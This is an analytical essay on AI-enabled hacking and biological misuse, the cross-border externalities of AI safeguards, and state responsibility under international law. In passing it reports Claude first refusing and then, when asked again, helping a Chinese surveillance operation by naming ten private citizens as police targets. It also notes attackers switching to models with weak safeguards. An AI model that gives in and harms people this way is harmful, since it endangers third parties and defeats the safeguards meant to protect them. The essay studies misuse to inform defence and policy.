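Single cases do not show how common misuse is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account got a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could have done. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

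Most of these users wanted help preparing for an attack. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, mainly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole sample. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of a user's score.

The jump from 33% to 56% is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues picked accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, so the sample cannot show whether the total number of attackers grew. They also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They designed the score to show which users deserve attention, not to measure damage. Because it is a sum, someone who writes dangerous software but never uses it can still rank high.

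On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

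Neither agency sells models or security software, so their warnings deserve some weight. But more AI-assisted attacks don't necessarily mean more harm, since some attackers might have hit the same victims without AI.

TeamT5's figure avoids this problem because it covers all of the groups' attacks, with or without AI. However, the published version has no starting number, total or dates. The figure might also have doubled because the groups received bigger budgets or new orders at about the same time, or because TeamT5 became better at spotting their attacks. The doubling is therefore a reason to look for better data, but it doesn't measure uplift.

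### How far to trust the reports

Almost all the cases come from companies with something to sell. Anthropic wants customers and governments to believe that it catches abusers. It reports that only one of its 2026 misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved its most capable models, and outsiders cannot check this. Dream and TeamT5 sell protection against the attacks they describe. Blanchard and Satter reported that Dream declined to share the data behind its findings with Reuters.

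Anthropic named no victims in its account of the 2025 campaign and left out technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could have looked for in their own records. It did publish such traces for several of the 2026 cases. It also admitted failures, which makes those reports more believable, because a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left the failures out. In one Chinese surveillance operation, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing dissent, then gave in when the user asked again and named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

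Outside confirmation helps more, and it makes the basic facts of three attacks fairly secure. Taiwan's government confirmed the July attack, though not every detail. Microsoft had already described how GTG-20006 reached its victims through hotel Wi-Fi. Someone also used an AI agent to break into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Trend Micro, a security company, compared the details it had with two other published reports and concluded that all three described the same group. The percentages and the use of the word "autonomous" are less certain than these basic facts.

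The larger problem is that some misuse is never reported. Anthropic regularly publishes the misuse it finds, but Lee writes that Chinese developers do not report crimes committed with their products. No developer monitors people who run downloaded models. When researchers do find such users, it is often because of a mistake. Dream's findings came from the archive, and Hunt.io's came from the unprotected servers. In a third case, an attacker's AI agent accidentally put his files on the web. Careful attackers don't make these mistakes, so the record probably leaves out many of the most skilled ones.

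Claude is prominent in the table largely because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. Its prominence doesn't show that attackers prefer it or that its misuse does the most damage. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases to publish, so they show what some operators have managed to do but can't be used to estimate the average case.

### What the models added

Measuring uplift, or how much more harm operators did with AI, requires knowing what the same operators would have done without it. No report on an attack can show this directly. Anthropic tries to judge uplift by looking at speed, scale and depth, but it has to imagine the comparison. The next best evidence is what attackers managed before and which parts of an attack the model took over.

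Industrial-scale hacking did not start with AI, and many of these operators were already formidable. Midnight Blizzard got into several US government departments in 2020 by tampering with software from the company SolarWinds, years before AI agents existed. ShinyHunters was known for huge data thefts. Taiwan counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day in 2025, only 6% more than the year before. Lee describes a Chinese contractor that ran an automated scanning system from 2018 to June 2026, with NASA and the US Senate among its targets. Human engineers had built the system, and its customers included China's Ministry of State Security.

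Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose operation allows a comparison between automated and manual attacks. He had DeepSeek choose targets and launch attacks by itself while he also attacked by hand. According to Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, the targets' security settings stopped the fully automated attacks. The confirmed harm came from his manual attacks, which got data out of three organisations and let him run commands on the systems of eleven more. DeepSeek may still have saved him time, and one man's results can't show how better models or better-built systems would perform.

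The evidence for uplift is stronger where the main obstacle used to be labour. The dating-app studio's 2.36 million messages in two weeks would have taken about 350 people, each typing one message a minute for eight hours a day without a day off. Some scam operations do employ hundreds of people, but a small studio that could not have afforded 350 workers can afford a model. The Malian consultant and the French-speaking activist benefited in much the same way, each doing the work of a team.

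Models can also supply a skill that an operator lacks. One Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in their own dialect, hoping to recruit them as informants on Uyghur fighters there. Claude also translated their replies as they arrived. A government could have found an interpreter for this job, though perhaps not quickly. Skilled operators benefit too. A Chinese group used Claude to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one part of that effort turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic identified two computing students in the group, one of whom had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

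Cheaper labour makes more victims worth attacking. Suppose an extortionist expects to get $5,000 out of a small firm. If breaking in takes $10,000 of skilled work, the firm isn't worth attacking. If a model does most of that work for $100, the firm becomes a target. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes the same mechanism. The cost of an attack falls while the possible gain stays about the same, so attackers go after victims they used to ignore. Small organisations with weak security stand to lose the most, wherever they are. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports a similar judgement by Taiwan's digital ministry, which thought the agents had given the July attack a speed, scale and low cost that human attackers would struggle to match.

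More activity does not always bring more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. Attacks that use more AI are not necessarily worse, either. In several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic investigated, a human directed every step.

On this evidence, a limited form of premise 2 holds for hacking. Models let small groups attack more victims in less time and let some people attempt things that used to require a team. Anthropic found no attacks that relied on an entirely new technique. None of the cases in the table shut down a hospital, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. The total extra harm the models have caused is unknown and could be anywhere from modest to very large.

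The record also lags behind the technology. The operators in Anthropic's cases used models less capable than Mythos 5, and the downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro has since roughly matched Mythos 5. Past cases are therefore more likely to understate than exaggerate how much models could help attackers next year.

### The biology trial

Biologists have compared people who had a model with similar people who did not, which nobody has done with real cyberattacks. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to use leading AI models or to rely on the internet alone. Both groups then attempted the same tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks were harmless but resembled steps that someone would need to master to produce a virus.

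The models made no significant difference. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

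The trial is good evidence that a chatbot from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Models had done very well on written biology tests by then, so the trial is also a reason not to read too much into such tests. Laboratory work depends on hands-on practice, and text is a poor substitute for it. But only about nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Even a small increase in the number of people who can make a dangerous virus would matter, because a single release could kill far more people than any cyberattack on record.

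The result may not hold for newer models. Anthropic, which tests its own models, reports that its 2025 models were far from being able to give even a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. It no longer offers that assurance for its current models, and it has put stronger safeguards on them. The company is uncertain about the danger, but it has not found that its current models can give such help.

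The trial also tested only novices, and trained scientists may gain more. Anthropic described five cases in which researchers got around its country bans to use Claude for work that could serve medicine or weapons. It did not accuse them of meaning harm, and none of the cases is an attack. In one, a researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of safeguards on the stronger models, this person could use only two of Anthropic's weakest, which helped mainly with clerical work and study design. In another, the newer Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a full grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Drafting such an application takes expert knowledge that the novices in the trial lacked, though it is far from making a weapon. Someone would have to repeat the trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as novices, to find out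 how much those models help with laboratory work.

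## Why one country's safety choices leave others exposed

A model's developer and the government that regulates it largely decide how much to spend on preventing misuse. Premise 3 is that this government bears only part of the harm from misuse and so takes too little care.

The rest of the harm is an externality, meaning that the decision-maker can ignore it because it falls on others. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves the price of a filter, and the town downstream pays to clean its water. If both are in one country, the government can require a filter or a court can make the factory pay. Neither remedy works well across a border. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models. If the chatbot gives out false health information, local law applies to the firm, but whether Meta owes anything is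 unsettled. Victims of deliberate misuse probably have an even weaker claim against the developer, because a criminal's decision comes between the developer's choice and the harm.

People abroad also have no vote on the rules of the country where a model is developed. In 2023 a US presidential order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. The next administration dropped it, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts. The order affected people's safety wherever American models could be used or misused, but only Americans could vote for president.

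### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose only one country builds capable models. Safeguards would cost it 10, counting testing, monitoring and lost sales. Without them, misuse would cause 100 in harm worldwide, including 8 at home. For simplicity, assume the safeguards would prevent all of this harm.

A government that counts only its own country's losses will not spend 10 on a safety measure that prevents a loss of 8. For all countries together, the same spending would prevent a loss of 100, so the measure is worth paying for. The other countries bear 92 of that loss, so they would be far better off even if they covered the full cost, and a contribution of anything over 2 would be enough to make the measure worthwhile for the developer state.

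Now suppose four countries build equally good models, and each would suffer 8 of the 100 units of harm. Safeguards would cost each country 10 units. If three adopt them, most attackers switch to the fourth country's models. A few give up, so total harm falls only from 100 to 90.

| Countries with safeguards | Total cost of safeguards | Harm worldwide | Harm in each developer state |
|---|---|---|---|
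| None | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Three | 30 | 90 | 7.2 |
| All four | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The first three countries would together spend 30 to prevent 10 of harm. The fourth could prevent the other 90 for just 10, but only 7.2 of that harm falls on its own people, so it declines too. Even if all four made a deal, they would spend 40 to save themselves only 32. The remaining 68 falls on countries that build no models, which would have to offer the four something, such as money or access to their markets, to make the deal worthwhile.

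The outcome depends heavily on how much harm falls at home. If each developer state suffered 15 instead of 8, the fourth country would save 13.5 by adopting safeguards after the other three had, so it would adopt them. But a country that went first would save itself at most 1.5, so none would want to. No country would have a reason to change course on its own, whether all four had safeguards or none did.

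Health economists have found the same two problems in controlling infectious disease. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes cases in which each country would eliminate a disease if it were sure that all the others would, and cases in which the last country would choose not to even after all the others had. Countries in the first situation need reassurance that the others will act, while in the second someone has to pay or penalise the holdout.

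Some AI companies already reason this way about their competitors. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic has said it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That makes sense for a company whose safeguards no longer prevent much harm. Mengesha approves of stating such conditions openly, but notes that this one relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm.

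### Weakest links, best shots and sums

Protection from misuse is partly a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it without contributing and without leaving less for others. This tempts people to free-ride, or let others contribute instead. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) added that the amount can instead depend on the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good).

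In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian applies the distinction to computer security, using a city's defences as an example. If the strength of a wall depends on everyone's combined work, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest part of the wall, safety depends on the builder who does the least. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder is enough.

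In Varian's model, each defender *i* chooses an effort *x<sub>i</sub>*, which costs *c<sub>i</sub>* per unit, and values a successful defence at *v<sub>i</sub>*. With two defenders, the payoff to each is

*P*(*F*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)) · *v<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*

where *P* is the probability that the defence holds and *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the two efforts. With the sum or the maximum, the defender with the most to gain per unit of cost does all the work and the other free-rides. With the minimum, the defender with the least to gain sets the level for both, because building higher than the lowest point is a waste. When defenders differ in their costs, adding more of them makes a summed defence more reliable and a weakest-link defence less reliable. If AI safeguards are a weakest-link good, each additional country that learns to build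 capable models therefore makes the problem harder.

Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more. Shirking on a weakest-link good is less tempting because it also lowers the shirker's own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with volunteers and found the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods.

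Those results may be too encouraging for AI. The volunteers moved in turn, whereas governments often choose without seeing what their rivals have done. The theory's predictions are also most favorable when everyone has similar costs and benefits, and a country that suffers little from misuse may be content with weak safeguards. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change in which players stopped cooperating when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI presents a similar uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be before its misuse becomes catastrophic.

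Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied the distinction to global problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* Jonathan Anomaly's 2009 review of the book describes Barrett's examples. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, since one country could build a system that saves everyone. Eradicating polio requires every country, so success depends on the weakest link. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change depend on combined effort, and small countries can stay out without doing much damage.

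Barrett credits the ozone treaty's success partly to trade sanctions against countries that refused to comply once enough others had signed. The Kyoto climate treaty bound only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could free-ride. Anomaly adds that the chemicals destroying the ozone layer had cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels did not. A treaty on AI safeguards is likewise likely to be much easier to agree on if the safeguards are cheap.

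### Hacking, pathogens and defensive tools

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find that AI safety includes all three kinds of public good, with shared testing standards as a combined effort, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest link, and technical breakthroughs as a best shot. Measures against misuse also include all three, and the kind depends on the type of attack and on whether the measure is meant to stop attackers or protect their targets.

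Safeguards against hacking protect people only about as well as the weakest ones do, because attackers can choose their model. The Chinese groups that TeamT5 tracked liked DeepSeek partly because it had few safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that a company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that a competitor would consider too dangerous to release.

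But attackers lose something when they switch models, because the other model may be weaker or slower, or may not work well with their tools. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, discusses in-between cases called weaker-link goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Hacking fits this description better, which is why harm in the four-country example fell to 90 instead of staying at 100.

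A contagious pathogen is different because it keeps spreading after its release without further work by the attacker, and it crosses borders with travellers. Most hackers have to break into each target, although self-spreading malware such as NotPetya is an exception. *The Corona-Pandemic*, an analysis of how governments handled COVID-19, argues that an outbreak anywhere puts every other country at risk, and that one country's lax controls can harm all the rest. If a model gave someone the decisive help in making such a pathogen, a single success could be enough to put every country at risk, however careful other developers had been. Safeguards against this are therefore nearer to a pure weakest-link good. It is still unknown whether any current model gives that much help.

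The attacker also can't control where a pathogen spreads. It can reach both the attacker's own country and the developer state. This gives most governments a strong reason to prevent such an attack and not to attempt one themselves, though it would not deter a group that doesn't care who dies. Because more of the harm falls at home, governments are more likely to need only reassurance that others will take precautions too. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers, as one would expect if governments worry most about harms they can't keep outside their borders. They have less reason to agree about ransomware that mostly hits foreigners.

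Defensive tools are closer to a best-shot good, because once one company has found a flaw and written a fix, everyone who uses the software can install it. A large country may find it worthwhile to pay for such work alone, and Blomquist and colleagues call states with enough resources and enough at stake to do so a "privileged group". Software companies also have a commercial reason to do this work, since their customers want secure products. However, every organisation still has to install the fix, and WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had issued one.

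Defensive AI tools can be harder to share than to make. In the research priorities from the Singapore meeting, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for AI tools that favour defenders and help them patch flaws faster. Attackers can also use such tools, so their owner may not want to give them to a rival. Blomquist and colleagues call the general problem the "safety-capability paradox".

### Do AI companies move to laxer countries?

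Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a company moves some or all of its activities to a country with looser rules to avoid stricter ones. If AI companies do this readily, a developer state that tightens its rules may lose the industry without making the world safer.

The evidence about AI consists largely of threats and predictions. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if its rules were too strict, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Companies lobbying against a law have an incentive to make such threats. Under the EU's AI law, national authorities set up sandboxes, programmes in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will shop around for the most convenient sandbox, which would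 be a milder response to regulation than leaving the EU.

Cryptocurrency offers a comparison. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sales of new digital tokens shifted to Europe after US regulators signalled in July 2017 that they might enforce securities law against them. Anyone in the world could buy the tokens, so sellers could relocate easily. A leading AI developer would find it harder to move because it depends on its researchers and on access to huge data centres, but publishing a finished model from another country would be much easier than relocating the company.

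A government can also make it pointless for developers to relocate by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market. The EU's AI law does this to some extent, and according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some observers see its reach as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the rules by moving elsewhere. To avoid the law, a company would have to give up its European customers as well as its European offices. This works less well against a developer that gives its model away and has no European sales to lose.

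Premise 3 can hold even if no company relocates, because attackers can switch models and fear of losing business can weaken rules. In 2025 the US Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual states. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose the AI race to China. Abiri argues that such fears are misplaced because investment flows towards well-regulated markets. But much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, which one review found had generally small effects on competitiveness. It is uncertain whether the effects would also be small in AI, where a few months' lead can matter a great deal.

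### How much of premise 3 survives

A country's weak safeguards expose others only if its models can do the harm in question. If a model can't find a serious flaw in a piece of software, its lack of safeguards doesn't matter to that software's users. A pact therefore needs to cover only the countries with capable models, which is currently a short list for the most advanced hacking. The list will grow, since downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by only months. Some harms also require much less ability, as TeamT5's cases show. Until other models catch up, safeguards on the leading ones give defenders time to fix flaws, which makes them more useful than the four-country example suggests.

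Self-interest already leads countries and developers to take some care. NotPetya hurt American companies as well as Ukrainian ones, and a developer whose model helps to cause a disaster may lose customers. Z.ai and Moonshot have both taken precautions with recent models. The figure of 8 may also be too low for a large country. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output, and if it suffered a quarter of the harm, it would be willing to spend 10 to avoid losing 25.

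But the United States would still spend too little on prevention. Suppose it bears a quarter of the harm, the first 10 of spending prevents 80 of the harm, and another 10 would prevent the remaining 20. The second 10 would be worth 20 to the world but only 5 to the United States, so it would not spend it. If attackers can switch to foreign models, even the first 10 may not be worth spending alone. Reputational pressure is also limited, because reputation suffers only when someone traces the harm to a particular model, and investigators could not identify the model used in the July attack on Taiwan. The defensible version of premise 3 is therefore that developer states take some care but less than they would if they bore all the harm, though no one has measured how much less.

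Open release also benefits foreigners, which is a harder problem for the premise. A clinic or start-up abroad can use the model for free, and a government that ignores this benefit may allow too few releases instead of too many. Özcan and colleagues cite estimates that open science adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, and that open-source software will eventually add about 2.2% to national incomes worldwide. Neither figure measures open-weight models, but their benefit is probably large too. In the one-country example, if safeguards also made foreign users lose benefits worth 30, the total loss would be 40, still well below the 100 of harm. If foreign users lost 120, the world would be better off without the safeguards.

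The balance depends on whether a safeguard can remove dangerous capabilities while leaving useful ones intact. This is difficult in hacking, where Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data had little effect. It looks easier in biology, because few users need the most dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report research showing that filtering training data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats. So the two-way externality is a good argument against banning open release altogether, but a weak one against filtering out knowledge that hardly anyone needs.

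Critics of coordination also worry that uniform rules would stop countries from learning from each other's experiments. The worry is reasonable while nobody knows which safeguards work best, since a mistake in a common rule would apply everywhere. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that coordination doesn't require identical regulation, only attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. For a weakest-link good, countries need a common minimum, which each can exceed or meet in its own way. A minimum also helps them coordinate. Varian shows that a weakest-link game can have many stable levels of effort, including very low ones, and that a legal standard of care can direct everyone to the best one.

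Experiments with rules below the minimum safety standard are harder to defend, because the country running them gets most of the savings if they work, while other countries suffer much of the harm if they fail. The EU's sandboxes are one attempt at a compromise, in which national authorities run their own trials under a single law. They will also test whether countries can experiment separately without competing to be the most lenient.

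## Tracing an attack and assigning responsibility to a state

Premise 4, that no country can close this gap alone, would be weaker if international law already required governments to answer for harm done abroad with models their companies built. Victims' governments could then insist on that duty, and a new agreement might add little.

After an attack, investigators have to find out who the operator was, which model the operator used, and whether any state is legally responsible. Answering one of these questions often does little to answer the others. A Russian-speaking group attacked Ukraine with an American model, and anyone can download a Chinese model, so a model's origin is poor evidence of who used it. Knowing an attacker's name also doesn't show that he worked for a government.

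### What investigators can see

The provider of a hosted model has evidence that nobody else has, including how the customer registered and paid, where the connection came from and what the customer asked for. False names and stolen API keys make the account details misleading, but the prompts still show what the operator was trying to do. The victim has different evidence, such as the malware and the addresses that received the stolen data.

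If the operator runs a downloaded model privately, no company has a record of the prompts. Investigators must rely on traces in the victim's network and on the operator's mistakes. They can rarely tell from malicious code which model wrote it, so they may identify the operator but not the model.

Lee, who studies technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argued in September 2026 that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than attacks using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. His reason is that Chinese developers don't report criminal use of their products. DeepSeek runs a hosted service as well as releasing models for download, so it could look for criminals among that service's customers and report them. But no reporting rule would help with downloaded copies that people run privately, because those copies have no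 provider to do the reporting.

The July attack on Taiwan supports Lee's view, because investigators could not identify the model and the government did not name a country. The case of an operator known as knaithe or KnYuan, apparently the same man whom Unit 42 investigated, also supports it. According to CybersecAsia, he used DeepSeek to target more than 460 systems, and DeepSeek did nothing to stop him. He also tried Claude Code and OpenAI's models, but their safeguards blocked his malicious requests and he eventually lost his account.

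But investigators did find knaithe's aliases, and they have identified other users of Chinese models without a developer's help. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that TeamT5 linked a series of attacks to Chinese state-affiliated groups even though it could not always tell which model they had used. In the Hunt.io case, investigators identified the model from the attackers' own logs.

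American investigators traced QScan, the Chinese scanning system that Lee describes, to a company and its government customers. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan and QTRouter, a second system that relayed the hackers' traffic. The contractors who ran both worked for Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, whose clients included the Chinese army. The case shows that investigators can follow servers, domains and business records without seeing any prompts, but QScan predates AI agents, so the case doesn't show how hard it is to trace one.

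These cases can't show how often tracing succeeds, because the most careful operators are missing from the record. Lee is right that when no provider cooperates, investigators lose valuable evidence and the operator is harder to cut off. Without that evidence, it is much harder to identify the model, but it is less clear how much harder it is to find the operator.

### When private hacking counts as a state's own act

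In law, attribution means deciding whether conduct counts as a state's own. The main rules are in articles that the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible if the conduct is its own and breaks one of its international obligations.

The actions of a government's own services count as the state's conduct, even when officials exceed their orders. If a Russian intelligence service uses Claude to break into a ministry abroad, the break-in is Russia's act, not America's. The actions of private people usually don't count as a state's conduct. The main exception is when they act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Private conduct also becomes the state's if the government later adopts it as its own.

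Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its operations. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 26*, part of an online legal reference hosted by a NATO-accredited research centre, sets out two tests. Under the stricter one, from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the state must have effective control, meaning it can decide when an operation starts, how it proceeds and when it ends. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway apply this test to cyber operations. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test for organised groups, which requires only that the state funds, trains or equips the group and helps plan its operations. A ministry that pays a hacking contractor and helps plan its campaigns, but leaves the individual break-ins to the contractor, could meet the looser test but not the stricter one.

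A company that publishes a model on its own initiative meets neither test for attributing its conduct to a state, and even government approval would probably not change that. In the scenario where private firms sell phone-hacking tools to a foreign government under export licences, granting the licence is an act of the state, but the sale is not. A state can also be responsible for helping another state break the law, but only if it actually knows what the other state is doing, not if it merely should have known. This rule covers only help to other states, so it doesn't apply when the operator is a criminal gang.

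### Due diligence, from a smelter to cyberspace

Due diligence is a state's separate duty to take reasonable steps to stop its territory being used to harm other states. A state that breaches it is responsible for its own failure to act, not for the hackers' conduct. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, argue that attributing such a failure is much simpler than governments seem to realise. Japan and Norway both value the duty because nobody has to prove that the hackers worked for the state.

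In an early case, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, drifted into the United States. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that seriously injures another state or people in it.

The best-known statement of the duty comes from the Corfu Channel case. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged British warships and killed 44 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 because the minefield could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly let others use its land or waters for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". But a state doesn't necessarily know about everything that happens on its territory.

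After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the court held Iran responsible for failing to protect it. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that in each of the cases the state knew about the danger and could have done something about it.

In 2015 a UN group of government experts applied the idea to cyberspace in a voluntary norm, which says that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving computers and networks. By then, as UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) explains, UN negotiators were discussing voluntary norms separately from binding law. A second expert report, in 2021, explained that a state has the necessary knowledge if it is aware of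 a wrongful act or another state has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to stop the act, but it need not monitor everything on its networks.

The ICJ gave the duty more weight in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held unanimously that all states must try to prevent significant harm to the climate and the environment, and that a state can break the law by failing to regulate private polluters. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* stresses that this is a duty of "conduct and not one of result", so states must use all the means reasonably available to them but don't have to guarantee success. Advisory opinions are not binding, and this one does not settle whether the same duty exists in cyberspace.

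### Which states accept the duty in cyberspace

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is already law for cyber operations. The table uses official statements collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence*.

| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | States |
|---|---|
| Binding | Australia, Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland, and the African Union in a common position |
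| Not binding, or not yet | Israel, New Zealand (in 2020), United Kingdom, United States |
| Undecided or unclear | Canada, China, Poland, Singapore |

New Zealand published a new position in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, so its entry may be out of date.

The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence of a general legal duty of due diligence, but added that a state "must take reasonable steps" once someone notifies it of harmful activity from its territory. China said the same year that no state "shall knowingly allow" its territory to be used for cyber activities that undermine national security or interests. That sounds like a duty, but China did not say whether it was describing existing law. So the two countries that build most of the leading models have not clearly accepted due diligence as binding. A victim's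 government can still invoke it against them, but they can reply that they never agreed to it.

Scholars are divided too. Kenny (2023) argues that due diligence always depends on a more specific rule. On his reading, Albania was responsible because it had hampered the right of ships to pass peacefully through its waters. He concludes that scholars want a binding duty in cyberspace but states have not accepted one. By contrast, Coco and de Souza Dias (2021), in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, find a "patchwork" of protective obligations in existing law. Their view is harder to refute with Kenny's argument because it doesn't need a single new rule for cyberspace. But a government that relies on it has to find an obligation that fits the particular attack.

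The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, delivered a first report in April 2026. Her work may eventually clarify the duty but is unlikely to settle it soon.

### Does publishing a model break the duty?

Suppose a company in one country publishes an open-weight model. An operator in a second country downloads it and uses it to shut down hospitals in a third. Has the developer's state breached its duty of due diligence, assuming the duty is binding?

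Nobody appears to have brought such a case. The closest worked example is Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 07*, which closely resembles the story of EternalBlue. Hacking tools leak from one state's intelligence service, and another state's military uses them in a worldwide ransomware attack. The analysis finds a breach only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone acts contrary to the victim state's rights.
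2. The acts take place from or through the accused state's territory, or through computer systems it controls.
3. The acts would have been unlawful if the accused state had carried them out itself.
4. They have serious consequences for the victim state.
5. The accused state knew about them or should have known.
6. It could have acted but did not take all feasible measures.

The Toolkit concludes that it would be hard to show that the state that lost the tools breached international law, mainly because the leak was a remote cause of the damage and no general rule forbids states from passing on hacking tools. When a private company publishes a model, its government is in some ways further from the harm, because it didn't build the tool. But the company releases the model deliberately, while the intelligence service had its tools stolen.

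The developer state can point out that the attack on the hospitals neither started in its territory nor passed through it, since the operator and the copy of the model were both abroad. The victim's best reply is that the company published the model in the developer state. In the Trail Smelter case, too, the activity was in one country and the damage in another. The ILC built on that idea in a separate set of 2001 articles, which require states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Those articles deal with physical consequences. Costa Rica argues that the duty also covers other harm, including harm done through computers, but most states have not gone that far.

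The developer state can say that it did not know about the attack until it happened. In the 2021 UN report, knowledge means knowing about a particular wrongful act, and New Zealand argued in 2020 that any binding duty should require actual knowledge. The victim can answer that the danger was obvious, because government institutes test models for hacking ability and Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3 because of the risk. Foreign governments also give warnings. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to his country's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

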